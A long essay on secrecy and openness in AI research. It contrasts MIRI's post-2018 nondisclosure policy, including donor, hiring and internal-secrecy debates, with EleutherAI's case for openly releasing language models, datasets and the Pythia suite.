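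He did not think MIRI was wrong to keep dangerous ideas to itself. If donors paid only for published work, researchers would have a financial motive to release results they ought to withhold, or might avoid risky subjects. But if donors paid anyone who claimed to have important secrets, charlatans could easily deceive them. A group may publish nothing because it has found nothing, because its members enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets, or because they are hiding wrongdoing. MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which he took as a sign that they at least believed in their work. But in his 2019 review he added that talented people have often spent years in isolation working on something pointless.

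Secrecy deprives donors of evidence about how research is going, as a calculation with assumed numbers shows. Suppose a donor thinks there is an even chance that a research programme is going well. If the group publishes freely, a programme that is going well has a 60% chance of producing an impressive paper within the year, and one going badly has a 10% chance. An impressive paper should raise the donor's estimate from 50% to about 86%, and a year without one should lower it to about 31%. If the group keeps everything private, no paper appears in either case and the estimate stays at 50%.

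In this example, the secretive group's silence gives the donor no reason to think worse of it. But a donor choosing among several charities will probably prefer one that has published good work and earned the 86%. A strong programme therefore loses more from secrecy than a weak one, because it gives up the chance to prove itself, while secrecy keeps a year without published work from counting against a weak programme.

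### Ways to vouch for secret work

One of several solutions the reviewer considered was for donors to fund secret research by people of impeccable character, whose moral code they understood and trusted. He wanted people who treated moral rules as binding, presumably because someone who believes the world is at stake might otherwise find a reason to mislead a donor. He did not think MIRI met this standard, though he stressed that he would say the same of many other organizations. Even if it had, its researchers could have been honestly wrong about how well their work was going.

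Alternatively, major donors could read the secret work and confirm that it was worth supporting. Small donors could then rely on their approval, or the organization could decide that it no longer needed small donors. The reviewer had seen no sign that MIRI was doing this, though he allowed that it might be doing so without his knowledge. Like a financial audit, the arrangement would need readers skilled enough to judge the research and independent enough to say if it was bad. Each added reader would also increase the risk of a leak.

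He also raised the possibility that employees might expose any wrongdoing without leaking dangerous ideas, but treated it as little more than a hope. Staff would have to judge correctly which information is safe to release, often while still depending on the organization for a salary. Relying on employees is also a poor way to discover that honest people are making no progress, because slow progress isn't wrongdoing they could expose.

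In a later discussion on LessWrong, a commenter suggested treating some secretive researchers like tenured professors. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky had shown insight into alignment in his public writing and that funders had then supported him to continue in private. Outsiders could therefore regard him as a good bet without taking instructions from him or trusting conclusions he drew from hidden work. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, did not object to such tenure, but she thought outsiders should give almost no credence to any particular researcher's claim to have the secret of AGI without some evidence. She suggested that people with a secret could demonstrate what it lets them do, have a third party evaluate it, or publish other work of comparable quality.

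Logical induction gave MIRI a claim to a kind of tenure, meaning funding that didn't depend on publishing further results. But success in mathematical logic was only modest evidence that MIRI could find a replacement for gradient descent. Tenure also suits a single thinker better than an organization trying to double its research staff, as MIRI was.

The reviewer had donated to MIRI for many years and considered its work groundbreaking and hard to replace, but in 2018 he decided that he could not "in good faith" give again because of the lack of disclosure. Another reason was that MIRI already had large reserves and a larger budget than any other group he reviewed, except perhaps one. He gave instead to two groups whose work he could read, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which had impressed him with the quality and volume of its research.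 He also planned to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already done, which is possible only when the donor can see the work.

His opinion of the policy had not changed a year later. By then MIRI had told its supporters that research was going more slowly than expected, but he gave this little weight because he thought differences in how charities rate themselves mostly reflect how optimistic or salesy they are. Discounting self-assessments is sensible when a reviewer can read papers instead, but MIRI's secret programme had none to read, so he was discounting almost the only evidence he had. The warning was accurate, and MIRI's leaders lost hope in the programme the following year.

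### MIRI's income and reserves

Other donors kept giving. MIRI posted its annual appeal within days of announcing the policy and raised $946,981 from 345 donors (MIRI, 2018), passing its first target of $500,000 but falling short of its second, $1.2 million. The total doesn't show how much these donors would have given if MIRI had published its research.

The appeal covered only about a sixth of the roughly $6 million that MIRI spent in 2019, so one reviewer, or even many small donors, could not have had much effect on its budget. Spending grew from $3.75 million in 2018 to $7.7 million in 2020, then fell to $5.4 million in 2022, the highest and lowest annual totals between 2019 and 2023. MIRI said it went years without a formal fundraiser after 2019 because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy.

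| Date | Reserves, in years of spending | Planned spending for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | about 1.5 | $4.8 million |
| End of 2019 | about 1.4 | $6.8 million |
| End of 2024 | just over 2 | $6.5 million to $7 million |

MIRI had $16 million in reserves at the end of 2024. It had spent less than it expected that year, and most of the money was in stocks and bonds, which had done well.

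Soares had expected fundraising to suffer, and perhaps it did, but not enough to stop MIRI from growing. The large donors may have trusted its leaders because of their record, or become more worried about AI. If some of them saw unpublished research, MIRI may have had the insider arrangement the reviewer wanted, unknown to small donors.

The reviewer had pointed out that any charity with large reserves is more likely to "go rogue", because it does not have to keep convincing donors of its value. From 2020 to 2024 MIRI kept most of its research private and had little need to ask the public for money, so outsiders could not inspect the work or put much pressure on MIRI to explain it. To their credit, MIRI's leaders volunteered during this period, when they had relatively little to gain from pleasing small donors, that their main programme had largely failed.

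### Requests for a record of past work

At the end of 2024 MIRI published a short update on its finances and plans. A reader complained that it contained barely any details of what MIRI had done that year, and asked why donors should choose it over other groups. A member of the communications team agreed, and said that staff had spent much of the year hiring, setting up new teams and moving to a larger office, and that some projects were not ready to announce. The employee thought it reasonable for donors to wait for a proper call for funds.

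MIRI made that call in 2025. The employee's answer that MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual projects did not satisfy the commenter who had asked for a list of past outputs and budgets. Several other charities that often change their plans, including Rethink Priorities, a research group with many kinds of project, still have to explain their results to donors who care about effectiveness. The commenter wanted to know which of MIRI's projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell, which failures had been reasonable bets, and what this implied about the current team's competence.

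Answering in a personal capacity, the employee counted the Agent Foundations team and MIRI's recent book as clear successes. The employee said that smaller and clearer projects worked out more often, and that projects had a chance only when someone with an ambitious vision took charge. The employee thought MIRI was "actually pretty calibrated" when it estimated a project's chance of success, but could offer no comparison to help outsiders judge its next projects because they would be unlike anything it had tried.

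Donors could check the claim about calibration if MIRI published its old estimates and the outcomes, with the names of sensitive projects removed. Garrabrant's forecasts for MIRI's public research in 2018 are a small example. They were too optimistic in three of five areas and too pessimistic in none, though secrecy distorted the test because MIRI published less than he expected. Still, the employee's answer shows that a donor can have as little information when an organization wants flexibility as when it fears spreading dangerous ideas. A donor who accepted secrecy in 2018 because of dangerous ideas might not accept it for the sake of flexibility.

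### Hiring through workshops

At the end of 2017, MIRI announced a goal of hiring around ten research staff over the next two years. MIRI (2019) reported that by December 2019 the team had grown by eight and included one person on a six-month trial. A ninth recruit would start in February and bring the total to 20. MIRI had nearly met its goal, and it planned to add about ten more people by the end of 2021.

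Much of this hiring may have happened before MIRI announced its policy in November 2018. But the new programme's technical details were private from early on, so many of these recruits had to take the research at least partly on trust.

MIRI found most of its recruits through a workshop series called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. Each workshop lasted four and a half days, and MIRI paid all the participants' expenses. It ran eight workshops in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. MIRI typically chose people for jobs and job trials from among the participants, and called the workshops the best way it knew to bring talented people into the field. A summer fellows programme served a similar purpose for mathematicians. MIRI also recruited from its interns, including Hubinger, who had joined the staff by the end of 2019.

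Garrabrant and Demski had reached MIRI by a slower route, after working on its kind of problem on their own. When a stranger reads a difficult paper unprompted and improves on it, an organization learns, at almost no cost, that this person is able and interested. A workshop is expensive, and its organizers have to find the participants first, but they can watch someone think for several days and learn more about what that person would be like as a colleague.

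The new programme also needed people who might never have come across MIRI's older papers. Much of the work was in Haskell, a programming language popular with people who like mathematical abstraction. One recruit had worked on OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2, and another had worked at a data science start-up. Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell programmer who had joined MIRI in 2018, helped to find candidates through his connections. Workshops and personal introductions were probably more useful for recruiting such people than more papers on logic.

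MIRI learned much more about candidates from a workshop than they learned about MIRI. Someone who has read a group's research can decide that its approach is hopeless and apply elsewhere. Workshop participants could discuss alignment in general and form an opinion of the staff, but they could not examine the private work they would be joining. Workshops therefore probably selected for people who trusted the organizers, and such people may be slower to notice when a programme is failing. The recruits' other qualities may have outweighed this, but MIRI's figures don't show whether they did.

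The figures also leave out people who never applied, such as any mathematicians who lost interest in MIRI because its papers stopped appearing. To measure the loss, MIRI would have needed to compare the number and quality of its applicants before and after the change, and to ask people who turned down offers why. MIRI was also growing quickly and had plenty of money, so it might have filled the same eight posts even if secrecy had put off half of its potential applicants.

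The donor who reviewed MIRI in 2018 was worried about how secrecy would affect the whole field. In his account, AI safety progresses when researchers identify interesting problems that clever people can't resist. Solving a problem brings credibility and prestige, which attract more people, who find further problems. If a leading group hides its best work, the field looks unproductive from outside and fewer people enter it. This effect would take years to appear and be hard to trace to one organization. MIRI's workshops worked against it, since some participants went on to jobs at other AI safety groups.

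The second hiring plan is also inconclusive evidence, because MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020, halfway through the period the plan covered.

### Secrecy between colleagues

MIRI's announcement was about keeping results from outsiders, but staff also kept secrets from each other. The most detailed account of this is *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), by Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017 who contributed to logical induction. She left before MIRI announced its policy, so she describes an earlier stage, when secret projects were new and people were still working out the rules. She published the account in October 2021 after keeping quiet for years, largely out of fear.

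Taylor wrote that MIRI became very secretive in 2017, as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many of her colleagues were working on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She and other researchers heard that they should not ask each other what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project might then have to admit it existed. Instead, they were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could connect people doing similar work.

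Taylor also reported that people discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AI would arrive, saying that a serious conversation about it among people in MIRI's circle would make AI arrive sooner. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was. Nobody pressed her to sign a nondisclosure agreement, but she found it hard to complain about restrictions on speech that seemed to cover the complaint as well.

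In a follow-up that December, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), she argued that MIRI had put secrecy ahead of a decent pace of research. People constantly encouraged her to think about the harm publishing might do, but not about its possible benefits or the harm of concealment. She thought this was a losing strategy for anyone who wanted safety to advance faster than capabilities. Some mathematics about extortion and binding commitments stayed secret because of consequences that, she said, were mostly unspecified.

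Her broadest criticism was that nobody could check whether the secrecy was necessary. MIRI made extraordinary claims about its potential impact but withheld the evidence that staff and donors could have used to evaluate them, because that evidence was supposedly dangerous. It also withheld the evidence of the danger, so researchers inside MIRI, as well as donors, could lack the information they needed to judge the policy. She contrasted this with European mathematicians of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, who kept their methods secret but used them to win public problem-solving contests.

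### Replies from Soares and others

Soares, who was Taylor's manager, replied that many of her claims seemed to him "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". As he remembered it, various researchers had wanted to do closed research, and there had been long discussions about how far the privacy should extend. They agreed that a project's leader could keep its results and general direction private. It was harder to decide whether the list of people involved could also be private, because if the members of one project openly named their colleagues, they might make things difficult for another project that preferred not to. At one meeting he tried to get everybody back to research by telling them to come to him if they were having trouble.

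Taylor answered that she specifically remembered hearing the rule at a meeting, as an instruction from her superiors. She had thought it bad enough to complain about, and MIRI might have changed it afterwards. She acknowledged that not everyone remembered the policy. Another participant in the discussion warned that her paraphrases of other people were more likely than not to misrepresent what they meant.

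Both accounts say that MIRI was running closed projects in 2017, that people worried about revealing who was on them, and that Soares offered to act as a go-between. They disagree about whether the rule was imposed on researchers or resulted mostly from their own arguments about privacy. After four years, this probably can't be settled from memory, though a written policy with a date and a reason for each rule could have settled it.

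Conditions may also have changed after Taylor left. MIRI said in 2019 that it had a fairly flat management structure with little bureaucracy, and that it respected researchers' ability to form their own views of the alignment problem.

LessWrong readers argued about whether a rule like the one she described made sense. One thought it obviously right to keep ideas about building AGI off the public internet, but "nuts" to keep them from colleagues who understood the danger and needed to talk to each other to do good research. Others replied that armies and intelligence agencies routinely restrict secrets to people who need them. Most of their staff are trustworthy, but anyone may slip up, and the damage is smaller if each person knows less.

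An example with assumed numbers shows that both sides have a point. If 20 researchers know a secret and each has an independent 2% chance of letting it slip in a given year, the chance that it gets out is about 33%. If only a team of four knows it, the chance is about 8%. But if the 20 researchers split into five teams of four and discuss their work only within their own team, only 30 of the 190 possible pairs can compare ideas. A company that already knows what it is building might accept this. For researchers who were still trying to work out what the right questions were, losing five-sixths of the possible conversations could be very harmful, and a go-between could restore only those he thought to arrange.

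The best defence of MIRI came from a reader, who argued that an organization that expects to have dangerous secrets should adopt its secrecy policy early, so that it can fix any problems with the policy before it has such secrets. By the time a researcher knows that an idea is dangerous, it may be too late or too risky to start writing a policy. Colleagues may already have heard the idea over lunch, and a sudden silence would draw attention to it. On this view, MIRI still had time to correct the problems that Taylor described.

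This is a good reason to have rules before they are needed, but not to keep every rule. Taylor argued that the ban on asking questions hid little more than who was on a secret project, which would not help anyone build AI. She suggested letting people say that they were doing secret work without saying what it was. In a very small team, even that might hint at the work, because colleagues know one another's specialities. But it would have let everyone else talk freely, and it seems a better rule than the one she remembered. Another reader suggested that many researchers might have found it simpler to say nothing than to keep track of what they were allowed to say. Taylor replied that the policy had been compulsory.

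A later account, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, suggests that secrecy within research teams continued. Kwa describes working on a deconfusion project led by Soares, who withheld most of his detailed ideas from the team because they were close to insights about capabilities. Soares saw some benefit in sharing them, but thought that good researchers would manage without them and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk. But withholding the ideas presumably lowered that chance further.

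Kwa's team also avoided discussing its work with other alignment researchers, on the theory that Soares and Yudkowsky's way of thinking was useful for both alignment and capabilities and might spread through the alignment community to OpenAI. Kwa thought the team had been "overly cautious". If a way of thinking counts as hazardous, a researcher can hardly discuss anything of substance with outsiders, and the policy no longer separates dangerous results from harmless ones.

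Taylor's posts are also the closest thing to a test of the reviewer's hope that employees would reveal problems without revealing dangerous ideas. She criticized the rules at length without giving away technical secrets, which shows that it is possible. But she published four years after leaving and nearly a year after MIRI admitted that its main programme had failed, which was too late for any donor relying on former staff for a warning.

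### Early gains and later costs

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, argued in 1989 that secrecy in military technology works well at first and badly later. A secret project loses the advice of outside experts, including those who could settle an internal dispute on its technical merits. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, in which powerful people have invested their prestige. Critics in open science attack cherished errors in journals and at meetings, but in a secret project the argument tends to become political, and whoever has more power wins. Secrecy also makes it easier to hide waste and delay.

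These problems take time to develop. People who trained in an open field bring its habits with them, and for a while they can keep secrets and still criticize one another properly. Kantrowitz thought this explained the success of American secret research in the Second World War. Leaders may notice the early success and keep the secrecy while the problems slowly grow unnoticed.

Kantrowitz offered few concrete examples, and some cases fit his theory poorly. Intelligence agencies and defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse. The US National Security Agency probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important code-breaking method, years before academics published it. Private companies also develop many of their products in secret. Everyone in this argument accepts that secrecy has drawbacks, but they disagree about whether those drawbacks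 keep growing. If they stay roughly constant, an organization with a good enough reason can tolerate them indefinitely.

MIRI's history fits part of the theory. Researchers reported almost at once that they thought more freely in closed sessions, and money and new recruits kept arriving for two years. Meanwhile, MIRI could still draw on work from its more open period. In 2019 the charity reviewer read criticisms of MIRI's decision theory by two academic philosophers. He thought the criticisms were mostly mistaken, but that the philosophers had convincingly shown that MIRI's researchers misunderstood the academic work they were criticizing. He suspected that secrecy had worsened MIRI's isolation from academic philosophers. MIRI replied that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, had just accepted one of its papers. But MIRI had presented that paper at a conference in 2017, so its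 acceptance showed that philosophers took MIRI's earlier work seriously, but not whether MIRI was still in touch with them.

The end of the 2017 programme fits the theory less well. Soares and Yudkowsky had staked a good deal of prestige on the programme, so Kantrowitz would have expected them to protect it from criticism. But they abandoned it after about three years and publicly admitted that it had failed. Perhaps MIRI's habits of self-criticism had survived, or three years was too short for them to decay.

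In at least one case, a problem with MIRI's secrecy grew worse over time. The reviewer knew of a result that MIRI had decided in 2010 not to publish, for reasons similar to those it gave in 2018. As far as he knew, MIRI had never released it, and he wondered whether everyone there had forgotten about it, which would mean that nobody was reassessing whether it was still dangerous.

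## EleutherAI's case for building and releasing models openly

While MIRI was keeping most of its research private, EleutherAI was training language models and releasing them publicly. Its members defended this as a way to make AI safer. But Connor Leahy, one of its founders, had earlier built a model and decided not to release it.

### Leahy's copy of GPT-2

When OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, it said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". The model was not especially hard to copy. According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a commentary from the same week, it had about ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's previous model, which had taken only a month to train on eight graphics chips.

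Leahy had little experience with deep learning, but he made a copy of GPT-2 in about two weeks. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* reports that he trained it for around a week on a cluster of Google's chips that was more powerful than OpenAI's machine. He put the code online with instructions for assembling the training data, and planned to release the model as well. He first published an essay explaining his reasons, and in an *Addendum* on the model's performance he asked anyone who thought he was wrong to get in touch.

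People at MIRI convinced Leahy that releasing the model would set a bad precedent. The stakes for this particular model were low, since he had found that it performed "significantly worse" than the original. One LessWrong reader dismissed his decision as purely symbolic. Another thought writing the essay was cooperative, because it gave other people a chance to object before he acted. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of consultation as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse.

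Leahy's decision not to release his model delayed public copies of GPT-2 by a few months at most, because others with the same ability judged the risk differently. Two Brown students who had never worked on language models before released their own version. In *OpenGPT-2*, they argued that an overwhelming number of people could do the same, and that defenders needed such models to recognize machine-written text. OpenAI released the full original model later that year, also to help people detect its output.

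### From the Pile to GPT-NeoX-20B

In 2020 OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, a much larger model, but let outsiders use the model only through a commercial interface. That July, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a server on Discord, a chat platform popular with video-game players, for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in public. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

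| Release | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | End of 2020 | 825 gibibytes of training text from 22 sources |
| GPT-Neo | 2021 | Models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters |
| GPT-J | 2021 | A model with 6 billion parameters |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | A model with 20 billion parameters |
| Pythia | December 2022 | A family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters |

The volunteers never built a model as large as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, but GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest openly available English language model when it was released. A global shortage of graphics chips delayed the project for months until CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, supplied the 96 used for training. The team left the training run's records publicly accessible online without announcing it, to find out who was watching, and an anonymous user of the message board 4chan was the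 first to notice.

### Studying dangerous models before they are dangerous

Leahy set out EleutherAI's reasons in a 2021 blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* His main argument was that safety researchers need models to study. The first AI powerful enough to transform society might be a scaled-up version of existing language models, in which case researchers could learn about its dangers in advance by studying smaller ones.

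A paid interface lets researchers test how a model behaves, but they need its weights for mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's internals how it computes its outputs. Very small models are a poor substitute because some abilities, such as picking up a new task from a few examples, appear only at larger sizes.

The post also cited GPT-3 as evidence that release was safe. GPT-3 already existed and no catastrophe had followed, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size would not end the world. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) accepted in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that releasing the model might speed up capabilities research, but judged that the benefits were greater. They pointed to research that earlier open models had made possible, including papers on how models memorize their training data, where they store facts and how they repeat common falsehoods.

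This is close to the favourable case in the rediscovery model, where companies already have a result and safety researchers would otherwise wait a long time for it. A member of EleutherAI also argued in an online discussion that its models were too far behind the leading ones to contribute much to capabilities. Another participant replied that access useful to a safety researcher is also useful to everyone else. That is a serious objection to releasing the best model in the world, but a company gains little from a model worse than its own.

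The argument therefore holds only if the models are too weak to help the leading companies but similar enough to theirs for safety findings to carry over. EleutherAI was probably right that models the size of its own met both conditions in 2022. But the longer a group stays behind, the more it has to assume that findings from old models will hold for new ones.

### How much the GPT-3 paper gave away

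EleutherAI also claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 "was done the moment the paper was published". The paper had shown that a simple, well-known design kept improving as its developers made it larger, so anyone with enough money could build a similar model. OpenAI had estimated its lead at about six months at best, and the post named six large models that other well-funded developers had already built. In Bostrom's terms, the paper was an idea hazard, and the weights added little to the hazard.

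In the post, EleutherAI also thought that the most dangerous 1% of people who might misuse such models would cause more than 99% of the harm, and that nobody could stop them from acquiring the technology. Black and colleagues similarly considered governments and companies far more likely than a random individual to cause large-scale harm. They found it curious that people who argued against releasing language models still intended to use them.

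EleutherAI gave no calculation for either figure. The claim about misuse also assumes that the most dangerous people can afford to train a model. A fraud ring or a small extremist group might want to do serious harm but be unable to train one. Such a group would fall into the "Goldilocks zone" that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, made up of the people a release helps most.

One analyst's 2022 study allows a partial test of the claim about the paper. He examined how nine language models similar to GPT-3 were developed and what their developers published, then estimated how much each kind of disclosure had mattered or would have mattered. The nine included GPT-NeoX-20B and OPT-175B, Meta's replica of GPT-3.

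| Information about GPT-3 or its training | Project | Time saved, or time its absence cost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code, which OpenAI withheld | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| Training code, which OpenAI withheld | OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A large enough dataset and the code to process it | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| Training settings, which OpenAI published | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |

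These are informed guesses, since nobody can rerun the projects with different information. A 90% interval is the range that the analyst thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. To estimate how much time the code would have saved, he started with how long each team had worked. The public record of EleutherAI's programming runs from December 2020 to February 2022, and he judged that having OpenAI's code would have saved well over a month of that work. He gave a smaller figure for Meta because its logbook covers only about 11 weeks and it had more engineers, with more experience.

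His method is clearest for the training settings, such as how strongly each batch of text adjusts the model. He asked what share of a project's computing costs goes into finding good settings. His own intuition was 35%, while a researcher who had trained large models at a company suggested about 10%. He gave the researcher's answer three times the weight of his own and arrived at 16%. He then halved this to 8%, with an interval from 1% to 20%, because developers could have started from other models' published settings. For a replica of GPT-3, the saving comes to about $440,000. The interval is so wide because the estimate is based mostly on two people's impressions.

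The estimates support EleutherAI's general point. GPT-NeoX-20B took more than a year to develop, and having the code would have shortened that by perhaps a seventh. The analyst thought a lack of computing power and skilled people had held developers back more than a lack of information. His figures also fit Shevlane and Dafoe's view that code matters more to weaker groups, because the volunteers would have gained about four times as much as Meta.

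But he was estimating months of delay, and the 99% figure is about harm. A two-month delay could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what people do with the time. The estimates show that the paper mattered more than the code to developers trying to replicate GPT-3, but they don't support a figure as high as 99%.

EleutherAI's releases helped other developers too. Meta used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B, which may have saved it more than a week. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, told Black and colleagues that it had trained its large model Jurassic-1 on the Pile. The analyst was 90% confident, however, that publishing training code a year or more after the original model would speed up the top companies' work on future models by no more than a month, because those companies already had their own code. He expected open weights to help people apply and adapt existing models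 more than build better ones.

### Six days in July 2021

Releasing weights made a large difference in text-to-image generation. On 19 July 2021, OpenAI released diffusion models, which create a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. OpenAI was willing to release them because they could draw only the kinds of object in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On 25 July, a member of EleutherAI's community known as RiversHaveWings combined them with CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. Using CLIP's score to steer each step towards the caption lets the combined system draw things that the diffusion models could not draw alone.

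EleutherAI conceded in its history of the period that the new system's pictures were clearly worse than those of DALL-E, OpenAI's text-to-image system. But training DALL-E would have taken tens or hundreds of thousands more hours of chip time, while anyone could run the new system in a free online notebook. The published research alone would not have let hobbyists do this, because they could not have paid for the training.

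The harm in this case was probably slight, and EleutherAI told the story with pride. But the case weakens the general idea that a paper gives away nearly everything. OpenAI may have been right about what the diffusion models could do alone, but people outside the company already had the other part of a more powerful system. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider what others could combine it with, including tools that do not exist yet.

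### Whether withholding protects the public

The rest of EleutherAI's case was about propaganda and other attacks on what people believe. The post argued that language models were only the latest tool for such attacks, and that restricting them would leave the underlying weakness in place. It compared them to Photoshop, arguing that society had learned to live with doctored photographs without banning the program or the study of image editing. It added that companies selling access through an interface could claim to have made the world safer while giving up almost nothing, even as troll farms and social-media algorithms did more damage.

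This borrows its reasoning from software security, which Shevlane and Dafoe had already argued is a poor guide when the flaw is in human habits. The best-known proposed defence, software that recognizes machine-written text, has also disappointed. OpenAI and the Brown students had both given detection as a reason for releasing GPT-2. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, EleutherAI's executive director Stella Biderman wrote that researchers did not know how to detect AI-generated text or images reliably.

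Biderman used this to argue for more openness, because outsiders could not properly test the detectors that companies were selling, and false claims about them spread. She was right about that, but although openness helped researchers discover that a defence failed, it did not give them a better one. EleutherAI had a stronger argument that GPT-3's competitors would soon make withholding pointless anyway, since this depends on how quickly others catch up and not on any defence.

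### What EleutherAI held back

Despite its reputation for openness, EleutherAI never adopted a rule of publishing everything. In the 2021 post it said that it would not release a model of unprecedented size, for example one with one quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a system might do. Black and colleagues warned that their argument for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release", so other developers could not simply apply it to a more powerful model.

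The quadrillion-parameter example is too extreme to be much use as a limit. It is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, and EleutherAI did not say what it would do with a model ten or a hundred times the size. Size is also an imperfect guide to ability, since better data or training can make a smaller model more capable. Still, the example reflected a principle that EleutherAI was willing to release models when experience with similar ones had shown roughly what they could do, but would hold back one that went far beyond that experience.

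### Research on a public server

EleutherAI made its conversations public as well as its results. Anyone could join the Discord server and read the discussion of a project from the first idea onwards, though a few channels for moderation and administration were private. Someone with a research question would usually run a small experiment, recruit volunteers in the general channels and then ask for computing time and a dedicated channel. Because members wrote to each other instead of holding video calls, a newcomer could search the whole history of a project, including failed experiments.

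EleutherAI's open projects gave people without a research degree an unusual opportunity. Phang and colleagues had seen people with little background in computer science become core contributors, or lead projects, within a few weeks. This evidence was anecdotal, and they did not count how many others joined and drifted away. One newcomer, Nora Belrose, heard about the work in an interpretability channel. She took over a stalled project on reading a model's intermediate predictions and turned it into several new ones. If the group had been closed, she would not have known that the project had stalled.

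Unlike MIRI's recruits, a candidate for an EleutherAI project could watch the team at work for months and leave if the project looked hopeless.

People who want to check results gain even more from open models and data. Researchers outside EleutherAI found that GPT-J was much better at sums that appeared often in the Pile, which suggests that it relied partly on familiarity and not only on a general method of arithmetic. Black and colleagues wanted to know whether the same was true of GPT-3 and a set of models from Meta, but could not check because the developers had not released the training data. They had a similar problem with claims that removing duplicate documents improves a model, because none of the papers making the claim came with trained models that demonstrated it.

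EleutherAI also disclosed some of its own mistakes. A programming oversight gave GPT-NeoX-20B a slightly different internal structure than intended, and the team reported this in the paper even though small experiments suggested that it made no difference. In another case, a bug made the model look worse than a rival on two standard tests. The team corrected the numbers, but for months afterwards people who had read the first announcement still asked why the model was disappointing.

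Working in public had drawbacks, some of which came from relying on volunteers. People lost interest or delivered late, and other groups could take an idea from the server and publish it first. Phang and colleagues accepted the loss of credit as a fair tradeoff. They worried more about spreading dangerous information, because EleutherAI could review a major release carefully but could not review every chat message, so it relied on members' judgment. MIRI's rules for its closed retreats let researchers talk first and decide later what was safe to share, whereas a dangerous idea posted on a public server is already public by the time anyone recognizes the danger.

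Many of EleutherAI's leading members left in 2022. Leahy and others founded Conjecture, where he adopted three levels of disclosure. EleutherAI joked in its history that he could now legally force his employees not to share infohazards. Gao joined OpenAI to work on alignment, and Ben Wang, who had helped build GPT-J, joined to work on language models. EleutherAI had been teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. Some of its contribution to capabilities probably came through the people it trained, and no policy on releasing models would have prevented that.

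### Pythia and the evidence of reuse

EleutherAI's case depends on outsiders using its models for research that they could not otherwise have done. EleutherAI currently reports over 100 million downloads of its models and more than 200 papers from its own research. Biderman told the Senate forum that hundreds of researchers had used the large models. These numbers show that people use the models, but they are a poor measure of benefit to safety, since one person can download a model many times and the download total includes people building commercial products.

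Pythia is a better test because EleutherAI designed it for research. Its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI trained them all on the same text in the same order. It also released copies saved at many points during training. Researchers can therefore find out when a model learned something, what text it had just been trained on, and whether a larger model learned it sooner. *Pythia* (2023), the paper introducing the models, used them to study gender bias, memorization and the effect of how often a term appears in the training text.

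EleutherAI released the Pythia models on 16 December 2022. Within a week, two papers had cited them and a dozen people had written to express enthusiasm. Researchers elsewhere were still using Pythia in 2024, when *Hidden Holes*, a paper on the topology of language models, described it as a tool for studying training and scale. Leahy had promised this kind of interpretability research in his post. A count of the safety papers that depended on Pythia would be stronger evidence than downloads, but it wouldn't show how many of them could have used another model.

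Before releasing Pythia, EleutherAI offered partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but by its own account it received no serious requests. Pythia offered similar material in smaller, more convenient models that researchers could compare with each other. The difference suggests that an organization hoping to help safety research has to design its releases for that research, because making models available does not guarantee that anyone will use them.

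Someone who had interviewed Leahy at length tried to estimate EleutherAI's overall effect on AI risk, using the harm done by the GPT-3 paper as his unit. For each effect, he gave a range that he thought was 80% likely to contain the true value, with negative numbers for harm.

| Effect | Range |
|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 to +0.2 |
| Interesting more researchers in scaling | −0.1 to −0.025 |
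| Possible harm from future releases | −1 to −0.1 |
| Interesting machine-learning researchers in alignment | +0.2 to +1 |
| Core members moving into alignment work | +0.25 to +1 |
| Interesting alignment researchers in existing AI methods | +0.1 to +0.5 |
| Bringing the two communities together | +0.35 to +0.8 |

He added up the ends of the ranges to get a total between −1 and about +3.3, though he acknowledged that probabilities do not combine this way. By his guesses, which are only one person's, almost all the benefit comes from people meeting, learning and changing careers, while the releases themselves look harmful or neutral. Defenders of EleutherAI could reply that the models drew those people to the server. They could also object that he made his estimate before Pythia and gave little weight to the safety research that open models enabled.

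### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

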